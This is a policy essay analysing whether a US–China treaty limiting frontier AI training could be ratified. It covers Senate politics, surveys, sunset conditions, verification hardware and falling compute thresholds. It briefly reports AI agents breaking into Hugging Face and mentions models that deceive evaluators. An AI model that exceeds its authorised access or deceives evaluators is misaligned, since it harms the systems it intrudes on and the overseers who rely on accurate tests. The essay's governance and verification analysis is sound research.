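| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | Trump refuses to slow down | Possible in return for chips† | Leading American developers; senators who want to keep the lead† | A US law, or a treaty and a law; Standing Committee† |
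| Halt to superintelligence, or MIRI's cap of 10^24 | Trump refuses to slow down | Opposed† | Most developers and the armed forces in both countries† | As for the higher cap, and US courts may reject limits on research† |

The United States and China could both agree to the terms in the first two rows and perhaps to parts of the next three. So far, Trump and Xi have accepted only terms that an American president can promise without Congress. This could be because negotiators avoid terms they could not get approved, but it is equally consistent with the president not wanting stricter terms.

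### What senators and the public have said

The Senate has never voted on an AI agreement with China. The nearest test of its attitude to AI regulation was a 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But many Republicans were defending their states' powers, which is no reason to vote for a treaty.

Republicans disagree about regulating AI. Hawley wants compulsory federal testing. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee responsible for most AI legislation, argued at a hearing in May 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, not by adopting European-style regulation. A treaty would need some Republican votes, most likely from senators who share Hawley's views on testing. But Hawley is also among the harshest critics of China in Congress, and in early 2025 he introduced a bill to end almost all American cooperation with China on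 AI.

On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The bill would slow American developers more than any term Trump has discussed with Xi. It would apply even if China kept building, so many senators who might accept a mutual limit would reject it. It is better evidence of how far some members of Congress would go than of how many votes a treaty would get.

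Before the September summit, other lawmakers urged Trump to seek a safety framework with Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times. Urging a president to negotiate is much easier than voting for the resulting agreement, particularly once companies have calculated what it would cost them.

A spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults suggests that voters would tolerate slower progress. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The question is useful because it included a drawback of keeping the rules. But it did not mention China, and about four in five respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

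The Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It reported that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. This figure combines two answers, and people who want proof of safety first might reject a permanent ban.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, and warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. People can also like AI products and still want rules. When the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing surveyed 566 people in April 2023, around nine in ten supported an ethics, safety and governance framework for large models, but only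 a minority supported a pause in training the most powerful ones.

None of these surveys asked people to judge a treaty that would restrain both countries and let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Support would probably fall once opponents drew attention to the inspections. Public opinion constrains leaders less in China, where they do not need voters to approve a treaty, although they might worry about a limit that led to job losses.

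### Does rivalry matter more than ratification?

On this view, the two-thirds rule is irrelevant because the United States does not want a limit that would make it lose its lead. Most of the evidence comes from Trump's statements. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Two days later, he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News reports that he put the American lead at one to two years and said China wanted to stop American progress.

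Trump softened his language in November but did not change his policy. In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. His view sounds right, and it implies that Washington would reject any cap low enough to let China catch up.

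China's intentions are less clear. Xi spoke about human control at both autumn summits but has not publicly offered to restrain Chinese developers. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Reuters that the summits had achieved the Chinese leadership's goal of "dragging things out" and continuing to talk. Kuo was describing the whole relationship, including trade, and Taiwanese analysts have reasons to distrust Beijing. Still, a country that is behind benefits from a long negotiation if its rival hesitates in the meantime, but Trump shows no sign of hesitating.

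The objection is correct about strict terms while Trump is president. Putnam's theory allows for this, because a leader can refuse a deal that both countries would ratify. Whether 67 senators would vote for a cap matters only once a president proposes one.

This argument is weaker as a prediction about later presidents. Rivals have agreed to limit weapons even when one of them was ahead. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and it still agreed to the partial test ban. But that treaty preserved the American lead, since both countries could keep testing underground. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer parallel to a low cap on AI training. Under it, the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once international control was in place. The Soviet Union, which had none, refused to accept inspections and stop its own programme first.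 That refusal by the country that was behind is a reason to doubt that American reluctance is the only problem.

A lead can also be a reason to accept a limit. If American developers are 18 months ahead, they could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. Trump's argument holds only if the country needs the whole lead, or if it could never resume at full speed after slowing down. The first is doubtful, but the second is more reasonable, because it is hard to make up for chips that were never ordered or to win back researchers who have moved elsewhere.

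Rivalry makes it less likely that anyone will try to negotiate an agreement, and it also makes an agreement harder to ratify. A senator who thinks of AI as a race that the United States must win will vote against a cap for the same reason that Trump refuses to negotiate one. A president who changed his mind would still face those senators and the companies that agree with them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, has made a related case against negotiating international AI institutions early. There are good reasons to wait. Negotiators who settled on a training threshold now would be designing an institution around a measure that may soon stop tracking dangerous abilities. Governments that don't yet feel threatened would agree only to weak terms, and a weak institution can make it harder to set up a strong one later. A treaty's public failure in the Senate would discourage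 the next president from trying.

The main argument against waiting is that the conditions for a good agreement may not last. The United States will have less to offer China in exchange for restraint if the American lead shrinks, and China may refuse to accept a permanent disadvantage if it grows. A government that waits for an accident to create support will also have to negotiate in a crisis, when it trusts the other side least. Inspectors will also need equipment that may take years to develop.

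Waiting makes sense for a treaty on training, since no American president is likely to sign one before January 2029. There is much less reason to delay technical work, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and testing ways to check how chips are being used. American and Soviet negotiators could write the 1963 test ban quickly because they had already spent five years finding out what each side could detect and what it would refuse.

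## Can an agreement be designed to pass at home?

Drafters can choose what each side has to approve, when its duties begin and how it can leave, though they cannot change the Senate's two-thirds rule or the interests of Chinese ministries. Each choice can win over someone who would otherwise block the agreement, but usually means the agreement achieves less.

### Settling the details later

In a framework treaty, governments agree on aims and institutions, then negotiate specific duties in later protocols. They protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed them to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Scholefield and colleagues report that the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a framework treaty for AI too. Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols in the treaty, with dates for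 negotiating them, so that specific duties follow.

A framework agreement that leaves binding rules to later protocols should appeal to legislators who don't want to set technical rules before anyone understands the risk. But each protocol needs its own ratification, so the harder vote is only postponed. The Senate approved the UN climate convention about four months after the United States signed it in 1992. No president submitted the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which contained the binding emissions cuts, to the Senate.

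A treaty could forbid training above a limit without approval and put the number in a technical annex, which a committee of the parties could change without another ratification vote. This answers the complaint that a fixed limit goes out of date, but many senators would refuse to let a committee that includes China set future American limits. Drafters could confine the committee to a range, such as 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, or require both the United States and China to consent to any change. A consent rule would protect American developers from unexpected changes, but it would also let China block a change that new evidence makes urgent.

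Legislators can also approve the negotiating aims before talks begin, as Congress has done for trade agreements. This gives the other government some assurance that a deal within those aims will pass. It can also reveal opposition early. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that bound rich countries without binding developing ones, and the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway. But approving aims in advance would also show Beijing roughly what Congress would accept, and senators who expect this may understate how much they would accept.

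### Duties that wait for other countries

American hawks will ask what happens if the United States ratifies and China does not. Drafters can delay entry into force until both have ratified, but any country whose ratification is required can then block the agreement. Nine missing ratifications have kept the nuclear test ban treaty from entering into force for decades.

The Paris Agreement took effect once at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of global emissions had joined, and no particular country had to be among them. An AI treaty could set its threshold by share of computing power instead. But Chinese companies own only a little over 5% of the world's total, so the treaty could take effect without China. For a limit on training, drafters would probably have to require ratification by both the United States and China, and accept that this could take a long time.

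Under provisional application, states take on some of a treaty's duties before ratifying it. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. For AI, this would reduce the incentive to rush through large training runs between signature and ratification. But a US president could provisionally apply only what existing law allows, and it probably doesn't allow a general limit on training. Legislatures also have reason to be wary of provisional application. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, yet in 2014 arbitrators held that provisional application had bound Russia and awarded about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

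### A pause that depends on danger

An agreement can also include a duty that takes effect only if evidence of danger appears. This might attract senators who doubt that AI is dangerous, since they could vote for a pause they never expect to happen. Scholefield and colleagues proposed a conditional AI safety treaty of this kind in 2025.

The proposal leaves its compute threshold to government AI safety institutes, which would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Above the threshold, public evaluators with access to a model's internal workings would test it at intervals during development, and accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure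 its developer paused. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and the treaty would need both the United States and China.

Developers should find this easier to accept than a fixed cap, because they could keep training larger models as long as the models passed the tests. Security officials would be harder to persuade. An institute may lack the clearance to test another country's models, so each would have to recognise the others' results. American senators would have to trust a Chinese evaluator, and China has no single official institute to play that role.

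The proposal gives a network of institutes the authority to pause development, but leaves open what happens when the American and Chinese institutes disagree. A rule that lets each institute decide about its own country's developers would be easiest to ratify, but it would also let a government approve a dangerous model that it wanted.

The evidence for a pause could also be disputed. Luca Righetti, whose work the proposal discusses, points out that failing a test for a dangerous ability suggests a model is probably safe in that respect, but passing doesn't necessarily mean it is dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests around results that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help. If governments agreed on such a test beforehand, they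 would have less to argue about later.

A pause that requires proof of danger may still come too late. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil have drafted a stricter treaty that would make developers show that a model is safe. This requirement would protect the public better if anyone could reliably show that a model is safe, but they concede that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. It would also lose the votes of senators who support a pause only because they think a pause is unlikely.

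### When should the limits end?

Companies and legislators may accept a temporary limit but fear a permanent one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments could decide when to relax a cap on training compute. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some outsiders could still catch up, and that no party can switch off another's chips.

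Finke found no earlier treaty, among those from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, that specifies what must be achieved before it ends. Most only say how a dissatisfied country can leave. The paper therefore judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in Finke's order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
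2. Sovereignty: a government can get out if its assessment of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: all parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
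| Extraordinary events, cited by a country that leaves | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgements. Progress in safety is the only condition graded high for accuracy, but researchers do not agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.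 A country could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how long a data centre takes to build. The fastest builder of a frontier data centre needed about four months, so the parties would have time to respond if an outsider started one. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which only about 28% had shorter notice periods. The stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires 12 months' notice. A departing country would also have to help the others confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI, which would mean giving up its AI infrastructure. This would deter withdrawal, but senators would be voting for something close to a permanent commitment.

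Finke's version should be much easier to ratify, because a hawk who votes for it risks at most a few years of restraint. Its weakness is that a government that wants the cap to end after five years only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke also warns that developers who expected a time limit to expire would prepare for it, perhaps by building up their facilities. A cap that continued unless the parties agreed to end it would reduce this problem, but it would lose some of the votes that the time limit had won.

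Reservations also let a state out of some of a treaty's terms, which could help a president win over a few senators, but between rivals, one side's exception encourages the other to make its own. Drafters could forbid reservations to the limit and the inspections and allow them elsewhere. The Senate could still attach conditions that bind only the president, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

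### Matching laws without a treaty

The United States and China could instead each pass a similar law. Neither would have to hold a treaty vote or admit foreign inspectors, which answers the objection that an agreement gives away sovereignty.

Chinese and American rules do not match yet. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a right to follow a model through training. A newer Chinese framework lists self-improving models and models that deceive evaluators among the risks, but it is only guidance. The American plan to put evaluators inside companies is only a proposal.

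Even if both countries passed identical laws, neither would have made a promise to the other, and either legislature could repeal its own. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed adding an international organisation that certifies whether a country's rules meet common standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A similar threat of lost trade helped persuade chemical producers to support inspections, but this threat would work badly on the two countries that make most AI products.

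### Can inspectors check a training run without seeing it?

Closer inspection would reassure hawks but put companies' secrets at risk. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to reduce this conflict:

1. Equipment at the developer's data centre turns records of its work into short codes. A code does not reveal the record, but the developer cannot later substitute a different record without the code failing to match.
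2. The other country receives the codes and chooses some to check.
3. The developer sends the matching records to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Programs there test whether the records are genuine and the work obeyed the rules. Only the result comes out.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for the first step. It would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, so it would not detect a secret data centre. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the records of what passed through. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. The device is still a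 design, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Other designs put the checks on the AI chips. A country would have good reason to suspect that a rival's chip contained a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. The two sides would still need a casing that both trusted.

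Engineers could not provide most of this soon. The next table draws on Harack and colleagues, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared data centres | Ready | Needs physical access and many inspectors |
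| Monitoring of electricity use | Ready for finding large sites | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, climate modelling |
| Codes from network equipment, checked in a neutral data centre | Equipment possible within months; a full system within a few years | Nobody has shown that it works at scale |
| Secure processing built into current chips | Available on some chips | As of April 2026, did not cover the many chips in a frontier run |
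| New meters on AI chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Older chips would remain in use |

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready, so a treaty would not have to wait for new chips. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but slow links to the outside, which would be enough to answer users' questions but not for a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. Ansari is more doubtful, because developers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

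According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of checking missiles widened the options for arms control in the 1980s and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could expand cooperation between the two countries. Better verification would help most with senators whose main worry is cheating, and with companies that would accept a limit if their models stayed secret. It would not give a senator who simply wants the United States to stay ahead any more reason to vote yes.

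Governments might also use AI agents to make their promises more credible. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. A country could then show that its agents would refuse an order that broke the treaty, without opening all its operations to inspectors. But the other side would need to know that the government used only those agents and that they interpreted the treaty correctly. Legislators have little reason yet to trust agents to stay within limits, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The proposal also concerns how states use AI, so it would not by itself limit training.

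### The treaty and the threshold

Barnett estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, so a treaty that limits compute could offer less protection by the time it takes effect. Suppose governments sign a limit of 10^27 FLOP because they consider models trained with more than that dangerous. The table shows how much compute would be needed, when the treaty took effect, to match the ability that required 10^27 FLOP at signing.

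| Delay as long as for | From signature to entry into force | Compute needed, slow progress | Compute needed, fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 2 months | 8.3 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |
| New START | 10 months | 4.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months | 2.5 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Cybercrime convention | 31 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^22 |

The last figure would mean eight H100 chips could do the job in 90 days. Progress probably could not stay that fast for 31 months, but even at the slow rate the limit would be 17 times too high.

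Meanwhile, developers would train larger models. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that pace, training runs would grow from the size of Grok 3's in early 2025 to the limit of 10^27 FLOP in about seven months. Developers could therefore pass the limit before a treaty took effect, and nobody can verify that they have deleted the resulting models.

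Even agreements that need no legislative vote can take time. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that one such arrangement, an emergency mechanism that American and Chinese officials discussed in September, was still not working in mid-November.

Drafters could write a falling limit into the treaty, so that legislators would approve a known schedule instead of trusting a committee. If the limit started at 10^27 FLOP and fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach about 4 × 10^24 after five years, an amount of compute a company could use in 90 days with about 1,300 H100s. That limit would be close to the 10^24 cap in MIRI's draft, and opponents would see from the schedule how low it would go. Under Finke's plan, governments would instead raise the limit as AI becomes safer. If Barnett is right about efficiency, they would first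 have to lower it to keep the protection they started with.

A schedule would also not help if training compute became the wrong measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules creates a duty based on the compute a model uses after training. An annex would therefore need to let the parties change the measure as well as the threshold, and legislators would have to delegate more authority.

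By Ansari's figures, new meters would take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, so Finke's five-year agreement could end first. Verification of a treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors and network equipment.

### Would an agreement that passes still reduce the risk?

Each concession may be reasonable, but together they can leave an agreement that limits very little. An agreement might let each country's institute judge that country's own developers, exempt the armed forces and allow withdrawal on four months' notice. Both legislatures might approve it, and senators might think they had dealt with the problem. But China could then clear its own models, both armies could train models without limit, and either country could leave soon after it saw an advantage in doing so.

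The record of treaties supports this worry. The Council of Europe's AI convention has 21 signatures partly because it lets governments choose how to deal with private companies. Scholefield and colleagues cite a review that found treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. A loose AI agreement would have no enforcement mechanisms.

Weak agreements are usually defended on the grounds that they become stronger over time. The ozone treaties did, helped by clearer science and the prospect of substitutes. The climate framework is less encouraging, because global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1992. AI seems closer to climate than to ozone, because the restricted activity is central to the companies' business. Governments would also have less time to strengthen a weak agreement on AI.

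Some modest terms prepare for strict ones. Barnett argues that governments need much the same monitoring to steer AI development as to slow or halt it. He also thinks it is difficult to regain control of chips once they have spread into unknown hands, and almost impossible to undo advances in training methods. A treaty that only required countries to register their chips would not make any model safer, but it could keep a later limit possible with fairly little burden on them. A promise to "address risks" would neither make models safer nor help keep a later limit possible.

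Negotiators can also adjust how long a duty lasts without weakening the duty itself. A five-year training limit with real inspections would reduce risk for five years. A fixed term seems the most promising compromise, because hawks and companies would have to accept only a temporary loss.

The agreement would still fail if somebody built a catastrophically dangerous model below the limit or at an exempt site, because the model would outlast the treaty. Military sites are the hardest case because neither army is likely to accept full inspections, so an agreement that can pass will probably leave out at least some of their computers. That may be tolerable while private companies build the most capable models, but a limit on those companies would give both governments a reason to move the work to military sites.
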